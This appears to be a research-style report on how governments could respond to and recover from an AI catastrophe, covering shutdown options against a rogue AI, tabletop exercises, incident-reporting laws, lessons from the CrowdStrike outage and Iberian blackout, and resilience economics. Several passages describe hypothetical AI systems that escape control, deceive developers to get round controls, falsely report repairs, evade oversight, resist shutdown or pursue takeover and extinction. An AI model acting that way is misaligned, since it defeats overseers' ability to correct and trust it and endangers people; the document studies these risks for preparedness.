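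A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power lines. Its effect on computers is very uncertain, because ordinary buildings provide some shielding and data centres may provide more. Vermeer estimates that reaching a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. The collateral damage would be enormous, especially to electricity supplies, and people might lose the equipment they needed to fight the AI system while the system survived on protected machines. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the operation for an attack and retaliate.

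Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but would still severely disrupt essential services. It would also be very difficult because the internet has many alternative routes and many of the companies that run it are outside the United States. A capable AI system might keep communicating over routes that people don't normally use. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system, and people would have to coordinate the rest of the response without the internet.

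AI programs could be a more precise way to stop a rogue AI system. One kind would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs, while another would hunt the system down and delete it. Both are speculative. Vermeer points out that a hunter might need as much freedom as its target to win, in which case people could lose control of the hunter too. The hunter's advantage would be that its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal its computing power.

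Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, that countries should coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. This is nearly as pessimistic as RAND's 2024 review, but it applies only to the worst case. Vermeer deliberately leaves out the measures that planning could improve most, which are local ones, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and any that need prior agreement between countries.

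The low chance of success matters as much as the collateral damage. In the example of the national grid, a shutdown with only a 10 per cent chance of working would not be worth the damage it would cause, even if the alarm were certain to be real.

Emergency stocks and generators would help people survive an incident, and could also help them stop it by lowering the cost of a shutdown. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if they know that food, medicines and backup power will last through it. If backups cut the cost of shutting down the grid from $1 trillion to $200 billion, the required probability in the original example would fall from 20 to 4 per cent.

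### How officials responded in exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people sit round a table and decide what they would do as a crisis develops. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same two-hour exercise, the first in spring 2025. The players took the roles of the US president's most senior national security advisers. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest. In one run, all 11 players were current or former officials.

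The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, there were reports of similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players discussed what to recommend to the president. The organisers then moved the story forward a week and revealed that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading around the world and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

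Every group got stuck on who was behind the attack, because the best response to one possible attacker would make the best response to another very difficult. Players saw an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to get forces ready, for example around Taiwan. If the attacker was a rogue AI system, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

Some measures, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses, made sense no matter who was responsible. Players could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that the attackers might have entered, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

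The players also found that they could do little. They wanted to shut down the most vulnerable machines but didn't know which ones those were, or whether the government could organise a shutdown with the many companies that make and run them. Some of the machines would have come from abroad. In one run, players realised that a rogue AI system might have compromised the telecommunications they needed to coordinate a response. Other players couldn't agree on what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

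They asked for a detailed response plan, rapid analysis of AI models, secure communications, backups for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to the Chinese government. In their view, the United States had not done the thinking needed for such a plan.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a different crisis. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. Later in the exercise, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, with few safeguards and no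 single company for the government to pressure.

The European players spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They had no trustworthy way to test the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. They also didn't know how exposed their infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Negotiations with other countries were too slow to help.

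Governments have also held exercises on more ordinary incidents. CISA, the US agency responsible for cybersecurity and infrastructure, held two on AI security with companies and foreign partners, described in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The agency used them to prepare a playbook for sharing information.

### What an exercise leaves out

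In the American exercise, the organisers told the players a week into the scenario that AI agents were responsible. A real government might not find out for months. The exercise shows how much depends on knowing who or what is responsible, but not whether anyone could find out.

The organisers had also written both parts of the crisis in advance, so the AI agents could not react to the players. This is a serious omission if the danger is an adversary that adapts. Organisers also have to choose how a crisis unfolds, which responders would not know in a real one. Both crises involved sudden, visible cyberattacks, whereas a slow loss of control over courts or companies might never cause a cabinet to meet.

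The players' list of tools they wished they had doesn't show that those tools would work. Smith and colleagues plan to give future groups some of them, such as rapid attribution of an attack, and see whether they help. That would be more informative, although the organisers would still decide how well the tools worked in the scenario.

Exercises are better at finding problems that don't depend on the details of the scenario. An official who doesn't know who has the authority to order a shutdown, or how to reach a foreign counterpart if the phones fail, will have the same problem in many kinds of crisis. Players in both the American and European exercises lacked independent technical knowledge, a plan for talking to the public, and quick ways to work with other countries. These findings deserve more confidence than any prediction of how an AI attack would unfold.

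### Reporting deadlines

Governments can respond only to incidents they know about, and several laws now require developers to report them.

| Rules | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | From 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

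New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline are long compared with a fast incident. Knight Capital's software did its damage in 45 minutes, and a computer worm that doubled every hour could in principle infect a billion machines in 30 hours. California's 24-hour rule helps when the danger is obvious, but a company may not recognise the danger in time. A deadline also can't help until the company discovers the incident, and Anthropic took until August 2026 to discover one that had happened in January.

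Some dangerous events may not be reportable. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mostly require reporting only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights qualifies only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and the developer may not find out whether it has. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, which the company must report even if nobody has been harmed.

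Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of certain diseases on a short list, such as smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose the same rule for incidents in which an AI system helps with weapons of mass destruction, a model's weights are stolen, or a developer loses control of a system.

They tested their own eight criteria on ten incidents, some with invented variations. Under the criteria, five incidents warranted an international response, two warranted an alert, and three were discarded. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but were harder to apply to harm that builds up from many small cases. For example, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, at the peak, of people who had not consented. Each image might rate as a moderate harm, but together they were severe. SB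 53 has no provision for adding related incidents together, whereas European rules for banks require this when computer failures share a cause.

Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing another practice from finance for ongoing harm. Banks expect some fraud every day and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set level. Regulators could likewise watch for an unusual rise in psychological harm from chatbots, once companies had agreed how to measure it. Officials might also use this method to decide when to respond to slow damage to institutions.

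Even a late report can help. If several companies' systems share a fault, a report from the first company affected could help the others fix it before it causes more harm. It could also help investigators work out who or what was responsible, which the players in RAND's exercise most needed to know. And if an incident lasts for weeks, a report after three days may still arrive in time to limit it. But to respond in the first few hours, officials need a phone number that developers can call, and a developer willing to call it before the law requires a report.

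### The American plan that is still missing

In early 2026, the United States still had no adequate plan for AI incidents, whatever the strategy and exercise required by the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act had achieved for other hazards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) states that the government has invested heavily in AI but "has yet to develop robust contingency plans" for the systemic risks of future systems. The report is based on a September 2025 meeting of about 80 officials and experts at the US Capitol.

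It suggests exercises on misuse and loss of control, independent government testing of models, and an office, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, to coordinate agencies. These proposals address much the same gaps that Wasil and colleagues identified in 2024.

US officials can get a hosted model switched off quickly without a new emergency law. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which in practice disabled them for every customer. But an export rule doesn't cover what hospitals or power companies should do next.

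### Is preparation worth the cost?

RAND's 2024 review cites uncertainty about the pathways as a reason not to consider response. Smith and colleagues, also at RAND, treat uncertainty as a reason to prepare. They expect the government to make much of its policy in reaction to crises, because nobody can foresee exactly how advanced AI will affect national security, and they argue that planning ahead would help it react better. The think tank CNAS (2025) likewise argues that uncertainty calls for better awareness among policymakers and a speedy response.

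Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes an economic case for handling AI incidents well. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected, whatever safety devices people add. If AI makes such accidents common, a country's gain from AI will be the benefits minus the cost of the incidents. A country that adopts AI later but handles incidents better could overtake one that started earlier.

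Suppose one country earns $100 billion a year from AI and loses $30 billion a year to incidents. A second country starts two years later and earns the same, but loses only $10 billion a year. The first country's net gain is $70 billion a year, and the second's is $90 billion. Nine years after the first country started, each has gained $630 billion in total, and from then on the second is ahead.

This argument should appeal to governments that care more about competition than safety. But an incident that begins abroad can still damage a well-prepared country, and Jackson does not consider who within a country benefits and who bears the costs. Most of these incidents would fall far short of a global catastrophe, so the argument supports generators and trained repair crews better than it supports a plan for fighting a rogue superintelligence.

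The case for preparing for a catastrophe depends on a separate cost-benefit calculation. A programme that costs C and would reduce a loss L by a fraction r pays for itself if the probability of the catastrophe is greater than C ÷ (rL). For example, a ten-year programme that costs $1 billion and would reduce a $1 trillion loss by 10 per cent breaks even if the probability of the catastrophe over those ten years is 1 per cent. Forecasters and AI experts disagree about whether the risk is that high.

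The disagreement matters less if the preparations are useful in other emergencies. If the same backups and communications saved $50 million a year in storms and ordinary cyberattacks, they would recover half the cost over the decade, and the required probability would fall to 0.5 per cent. If they saved $100 million a year, the programme would pay for itself even if no AI catastrophe happened. The case for funding a plan that only works against a rogue AI system depends much more on how likely people think that danger is.

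## Recovery: evidence from other disasters and its limits for AI

A hospital that loses power needs a generator, whether the cause is a storm, a careless technician or an AI system. Planners can therefore plan by effect, which means working out what people would lose and how to replace it, without first predicting how the disaster will begin. RAND's 2024 review instead treated recovery as "not applicable" because the pathways to disaster were uncertain.

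| What people lose | What planners can prepare | How the preparation could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Generators; power stations that can start without the grid | Fuel runs out before the grid returns |
| Food | Stocks, rationing plans, other ways of producing food | Lorries have no fuel |
| Communications | Radios, printed lists of contacts | Staff have never practised using them |
| Payments | Cash, paper records of debts | Shops run out of change or refuse credit |
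| Trustworthy data | Copies kept offline, checks before anyone uses them | The copies contain the same false entries |

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, recommend backups of this kind but warn that a backup may depend on the infrastructure it is meant to replace. Planners also need some idea of how long each loss could last and which losses could happen together. Past disasters provide evidence on both.

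### A faulty update on 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a software update that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Neowin's *Systems paralyzed by CrowdStrike within 78 minutes*. By then the update had reached 8.5 million devices. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) puts this at less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Withdrawing the update protected other computers but didn't repair those that had already crashed. Technicians couldn't install the repair over the internet, so somebody had to go to each machine.

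Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on American hospitals. They were already checking every few hours whether hospitals' online services responded, for a project on ransomware, and they detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34 per cent). Of the outages they found by scanning internet addresses, 58 per cent ended within six hours and 8 per cent lasted more than 48 hours. More than a fifth of the 1,098 services that failed dealt directly with patient care, such as access to health records, scans and fetal monitors. Because they measured from outside the hospitals, they couldn't tell whether staff found another way to work or how many patients were harmed.

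By 24 July more than 97 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, the programs it runs on customers' computers, were back online, according to ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*. Microsoft expected full recovery to take several weeks. Industries relying on physical computers took longer to recover, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500*, which estimates that the outage cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. About a quarter of those companies had some disruption, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Parametrix's chief executive thought the worldwide loss could reach $15 billion, with insurance covering at most a fifth.

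The outage was an accident, and CrowdStrike helped its customers repair the damage. Recovery from a deliberate attack usually takes much longer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* gives an average of more than 24 days for hospitals that fall back on emergency procedures after a successful cyberattack. For health-care organisations whose record systems stopped responding in the outage, Tully and colleagues found a median of 5.1 hours. One figure is an average and the other a median, and they measure different things, but these differences probably don't explain a hundredfold gap.

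Part of the extra time goes into checking which systems staff can trust. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* describes an attack on a hospital where one radiotherapy server was working again by the middle of the second day. Even so, some patients, fewer than ten, waited an extra two weeks to start treatment because staff had to rebuild the system that plans radiation doses. When the original planning system came back, physicists tested it and then used it to check the plans made on the temporary one. Such testing matters because a planning system that gives the wrong dose is more dangerous than one that is switched off.

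### Restarting a power grid

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in more than 20 years and the first of its kind in *28 April 2025 Blackout*. It affected around 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*.

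Operators began restoring power at 12:44, 11 minutes after the failure, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2,200 MW power production loss*. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so the operators began with hydroelectric plants that can start by themselves, which is called a black start. Each plant supplies a small island of the grid, and operators gradually join the islands together. Some of the first attempts failed and some lines kept disconnecting, according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest, but by 15:30 Spain had eight islands running and had partly reconnected to the rest of Europe. Portugal's transmission grid was complete again at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00, about fifteen and a half hours after the failure. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that observers considered the recovery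 a masterstroke for an outage of that size.

ENTSO-E's expert panel published its final explanation in March 2026, nearly 11 months after the blackout. It found many interacting causes, including unstable voltage and power stations that disconnected one after another. Operators had restored the grid long before this explanation was available. They needed to know which lines and plants still worked, but they didn't need a complete explanation of the failure. This is strong evidence that people can prepare for recovery without knowing how a failure will happen.

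That preparation needs practice. According to Digital Substation, the panel recommended compulsory black-start tests every three years, or after significant changes to certain control systems.

Spain and Portugal had two advantages that people might not have after a global catastrophe. The rest of the European grid was still working, and the operators could restart the system with the equipment they had. If an attack or a solar storm had destroyed large transformers, restoring power might have taken much longer. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) notes that these transformers are often custom-built and take 12 to 24 months to produce.

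### Feeding people after a global failure

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated what would happen to harvests if electricity failed around the world and industry stopped. They name four possible causes: a solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic so deadly that people were afraid to go to work. Their model doesn't depend on which of these happens. It uses data on how yields vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, and covers four crops that provide 57 per cent of the calories people eat.

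| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

In the first year, farmers ration their remaining fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, which gives them time to make tools and learn other methods before the supplies run out. Highly industrialised farming suffers most. Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75 per cent of their production, while Africa's average loss is about 26 per cent.

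Losses would probably be larger than the model estimates, because it leaves out shortages of several things farmers need, including seed. Most corn is grown from hybrid seed that produces only one good harvest, and farmers might not have enough seed from older varieties to replace it.

World food reserves would typically feed everyone for four to seven months. If harvests fell by 40 per cent and people ate as much as before, six months of reserves would cover the shortfall for 15 months. People could make the reserves last longer by eating grain that now goes to animals, but only if they could transport it. Governments could make the shortage worse by banning exports.

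Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, studied almost the opposite problem, in which every crop in the world dies at once and none can grow again, but power stations, factories and roads still work. The United States has to manage without foreign trade. If the crops died in September, when US stocks are lowest, stored crops would last 21 to 22 months, provided people ate 2,100 kilocalories a day, wasted less and stopped feeding grain to animals. If they died in December, the stocks would last almost 70 months. Extra fishing and sugar made from wood could add a few months if fish and trees survived.

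During that time the country would have to build a new food industry. Richards' best option is edible bacteria grown on natural gas, which companies already produce as animal feed. Feeding everyone in the United States this way would take about 16 per cent of the country's annual gas production, 6 per cent of its electricity and $530 billion worth of factories. Growing enough crops under lamps would take almost seven times as much electricity as the country generates.

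If the disaster struck in September, builders would have little time to spare and might need engineering plans prepared in advance. The bacteria also don't provide complete nutrition. Richards chose the United States because it is one of the countries most likely to succeed, so the result is weak evidence about poorer countries with smaller stocks.

The two sets of preparations can't simply be combined. Richards' factories need the electricity and industry that Moersdorf and colleagues assume people have lost, and low-technology farming doesn't help if crops can't grow. Planners therefore still have to consider which losses could happen together, which depends partly on the pathway. A solar storm damages grids but leaves crops alive, while an attacker using AI might choose to damage both.

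### What recovery would require after an AI catastrophe

The comparison with other disasters is useful for some AI catastrophes and misleading for others.

| Outcome | What recovery would require | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded disaster that AI amplified | Repairs, supplies and medical care | Blackouts, pandemics, software outages |
| Damage while a hostile system is still active | Containing the system, and repairs that it can't undo | Cyberattacks and wars |
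| Gradual transfer of decisions to AI | People with the skill and authority to take decisions back | Loss of older farming skills |
| Permanent disempowerment | Recovery is impossible by definition | No complete historical case |
| Extinction | Recovery is impossible by definition | None for humanity |

The evidence from other disasters applies best to bounded cases, such as a pandemic or a blackout that AI helped to cause. But AI could make such events larger or more numerous. CrowdStrike's update reached a third of the hospitals in Tully and colleagues' study, and a fault in a widely used AI model could spread similarly. A hospital whose emergency procedures depend on that model would have no real backup.

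Repair is much harder if the system that caused the damage is still active. Suppose that every day crews repair a share *a* of the broken equipment, while the hostile system disables a share *b* of the working equipment. The proportion that works eventually settles at:

Share working = a ÷ (a + b)

After an ordinary disaster, *b*, the share of working equipment disabled each day, is zero, so all the equipment is eventually repaired. If crews repair 20 per cent of the broken equipment each day and the AI system disables 5 per cent of the rest, recovery stops with 80 per cent of the equipment working. If the system disables 20 per cent instead, recovery stops at 50 per cent. Extra crews raise this level, but it can reach 100 per cent only if the emergency response contains the system.

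The Spanish and Portuguese operators had no such opponent. Ransomware is a closer comparison, but many criminals want a payment, which gives them a reason to let the victim recover. A hostile AI system might not have that reason, and it could falsely report that a repair had worked. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios also points to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so planners shouldn't treat this outcome as too remote to prepare for.

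#### When nothing appears to be broken

If people hand over decisions to AI gradually, there may be no blackout or crash to trigger a recovery plan. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an organisation can keep the legal right to switch off an AI system and still be unable to do so in practice, because nobody can do the work without it.

Recovery then depends on what people kept while the system was working well. Sienicki and Sienicki list expertise, the right to challenge decisions, independent infrastructure and workable alternatives. People can easily lose these without noticing. If a tenth of the staff who can do a job without AI leave each year and nobody replaces them, only about a third remain after ten years.

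Farming has already gone through a similar change. Moersdorf and colleagues expect many farmers would struggle to return to older methods, but they note that some small farms still use them and could teach others. An agency could likewise keep a small team that knows how to work without AI. It could also do some of its work without AI for one day a year, much as grid operators test a black start. Such tests cost money and lower output, and managers under competitive pressure will be tempted to cancel them.

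#### Permanent loss of control and extinction

Permanent disempowerment means that people lose meaningful influence over the future and every realistic way of regaining it. They might still be numerous and even prosperous. RAND's "not applicable" fits this outcome, but nobody could easily tell when it had happened. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that failing to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. If people gave up too early, they could make a temporary loss permanent.

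For extinction, the useful question is whether anyone would survive. RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined how an AI system might try to kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. Vermeer, who led the study, describes the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team started with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

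Nuclear weapons fitted the hypothesis, because some people would probably survive and could rebuild even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone if the AI system could also reach communities that isolated themselves. The team found another possible route to extinction in industrial greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of these gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

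Vermeer argues that none of this could happen by accident. The AI system would need extinction as an objective, control of the necessary physical systems, and the ability to win people's help and hide its actions. It would also have to keep operating after society collapsed to kill the last survivors. Food stocks and isolated refuges could make that harder, so they have some value even against extinction.

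The Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI system wouldn't need to kill everyone to take control. It could force people to submit and then cause extinction at any time and by any means. The organisation's example is the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, after which the Netherlands surrendered. The bombing killed 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or about one in every 8,000.

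The objection exposes a gap in an analysis of how hard it is to kill everybody directly. The example is less useful as evidence that people cannot regain control once they lose it, since the occupation ended after five years, largely because foreign armies defeated Germany. After a worldwide AI takeover, there would be no foreign army to help, so people could use only what they had kept out of the AI system's reach.

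Sienicki and Sienicki provide a way to put these outcomes into one calculation. They count three as permanent: extinction, permanent disempowerment, and an irreversible collapse in which people survive but can't rebuild a viable civilisation. If Q is the probability of avoiding all three after a catastrophe, then:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

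The last term covers a gradual loss of control that no sudden disaster precedes, which the earlier formula for layered defences leaves out. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of these probabilities. Their formula shows why Q, the chance of recovering from a catastrophe, is a poor measure of success by itself. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent and Q is 90 per cent, so the first term is 1 per cent. Better prevention then cuts the probability of catastrophe to 4 per cent, mostly by stopping milder cases, and Q falls to 80 per cent. The first term is now 0.8 per cent, so the world is safer even though Q has fallen.

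### Choosing between a targeted and a general plan

A government with a limited budget may have to choose between preparing thoroughly for one pathway to catastrophe and preparing less thoroughly for many. For example, it might be able to afford either a stock of drugs against particular pathogens or a general supply of food, generators and radios, but not both.

| If a catastrophe follows this pathway | Loss averted by the targeted plan | Loss averted by the general plan |
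|---|---|---|
| The pathway the targeted plan is for | 80 | 30 |
| Any other pathway that allows recovery | 0 | 30 |
| Permanent loss of control | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that, if a catastrophe happens, there is a 25 per cent chance that it is a permanent loss of control. The general plan helps in the other 75 per cent of cases, so on average it averts 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 units. If the targeted pathway has probability *p*, the targeted plan averts 80*p* on average. It is better only if:

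80p > 22.5, or p > 28.1 per cent

The targeted pathway would have to account for more than a quarter of all catastrophes, and for 37.5 per cent (30 ÷ 80) of those that allow recovery. The second figure does not depend on the probability of permanent loss of control, so planners who disagree about that probability can still agree on which recovery plan to buy. Their disagreement matters when they divide spending between recovery and prevention.

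Planners are unlikely to know *p*. If experts' estimates range from 10 to 40 per cent, the targeted plan averts between 8 and 32 units on average, while the general plan averts 22.5 whichever expert is right. The targeted plan could therefore avert up to 14.5 fewer units on average than the general plan, or up to 9.5 more. The general plan is more robust, meaning that it performs acceptably across the plausible range even where it isn't the best. Methods for deep uncertainty are used to find strategies like this.

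Whether a plan is robust depends on the test, however. The general plan can do 50 units worse than the targeted plan, while the targeted plan can do only 30 units worse than the general one. A planner who ignored the probabilities and compared single outcomes might therefore choose the targeted plan. An official who calls a plan robust should say which comparison supports that claim.

The steady 30 units in the table are also optimistic. Suppose a hostile system remained active in another 25 per cent of catastrophes and destroyed so many supplies that the general plan averted only 10 units there. The general plan's average would fall to 17.5, and the targeted plan would be better whenever its pathway had a probability above 22 per cent. General plans keep more of their advantage if planners disperse the supplies and keep the controls offline.

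The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI policy. It describes the views that AI is overhyped, that it is powerful but manageable, and that it may develop into autonomous systems beyond human control. It recommends policies that remain useful across a range of futures instead of ones that depend on a single view being right. Better cybersecurity and public health plans fit this advice because they would be useful even if AI progress stopped, although they would do less against a system that nobody could control.

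### Should more money go to resilience?

Resilience is the ability to withstand a disaster and recover from it. Founders Pledge, which runs a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, gives four reasons to support it in *Building global resilience to AI risks*. Resilience provides another defence if prevention fails. The same measures can help against several AI risks, as well as pandemics and nuclear war. Few donors pay for them. They may also be easier to achieve than prevention, because competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems, whereas resilience planners can build on existing crisis management. The fund gave the think tank CNAS $156,770 to study how the US government could detect and respond to threats from advanced AI.

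The best supported of these reasons is that the same measures are useful in several disasters. Operators in Spain and Portugal could use black starts even though the blackout was the first of its kind. The claim that resilience is easier is more doubtful. Founders Pledge's own list includes reliable ways to shut down dangerous AI systems and training for officials in resisting manipulation by them, and both could be very difficult against a capable system. And a shortage of donors doesn't prove that extra money would achieve much.

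Jackson points out that individuals, companies and local governments can all contribute to resilience without waiting for a national AI policy, and that resilience becomes more valuable as AI incidents become more severe and spread more easily between organisations.

#### False reassurance

A recovery plan could make people less careful. Politicians might approve a risky system because they believe society could cope with a failure, or a company might cite the plan to argue against regulation. The Federation of American Scientists recommends resilience but warns that it "should not excuse preventable upstream risks".

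A plan that averts 30 per cent of the loss from a catastrophe brings no net benefit if the reassurance it gives raises the probability of that catastrophe by 43 per cent, for example from 1 to 1.43 per cent. Nobody seems to have measured whether plans for AI disasters have such an effect. Officials can reduce the danger by publishing what a plan can't do and by making approval of a risky system depend on the system's own safety. They could also test the plan in exercises, since people are unlikely to be reassured by a plan that fails one.

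#### Money diverted from prevention

Money spent on recovery can't also pay for safety research, and some preparations are very expensive. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* estimates that protecting the US grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion, and that doing so worldwide would cost around $100 billion. Protection against cyberattacks would cost more. Taking that much from research on controlling AI could easily increase the overall risk.

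Governments and electricity companies would probably pay for most of this work, however, and they have reasons unrelated to AI for doing it. Other preparations are much cheaper. Engineers could design and test a plant for making food from natural gas now, whereas the $530 billion in Richards' estimate would be due only after a disaster. Competition for skilled people may be a more serious problem, because few people understand how to contain a capable AI system, and those who do could work on either prevention or response.

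#### Uselessness against the worst outcomes

Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, argues that other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". Krueger expects AI to surpass people in every area in roughly five years unless something changes, and thinks complete disempowerment and extinction could then be more likely than not. Krueger proposes an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems.

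The strength of this argument depends on what share of catastrophes would allow recovery. In the example of the two plans, the general plan averts an average of 22.5 units when permanent loss of control makes up 25 per cent of catastrophes. The average falls to 12 units at 60 per cent and to 3 at 90 per cent. Someone who accepts the 90 per cent figure has good reason to put nearly everything into prevention, but there is good reason to fund recovery too if AI-assisted cyberattacks and pandemics seem much more likely than a takeover.

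Vermeer also considers extinction possible, but he rejects shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits. He recommends instead reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. This doesn't answer Krueger's case for a ban, which rests on a much higher estimate of the danger. But these measures could interrupt a route to extinction whether or not governments agree to a ban. For example, a surveillance system that detects a new pathogen early gives isolated communities more time to close themselves off.
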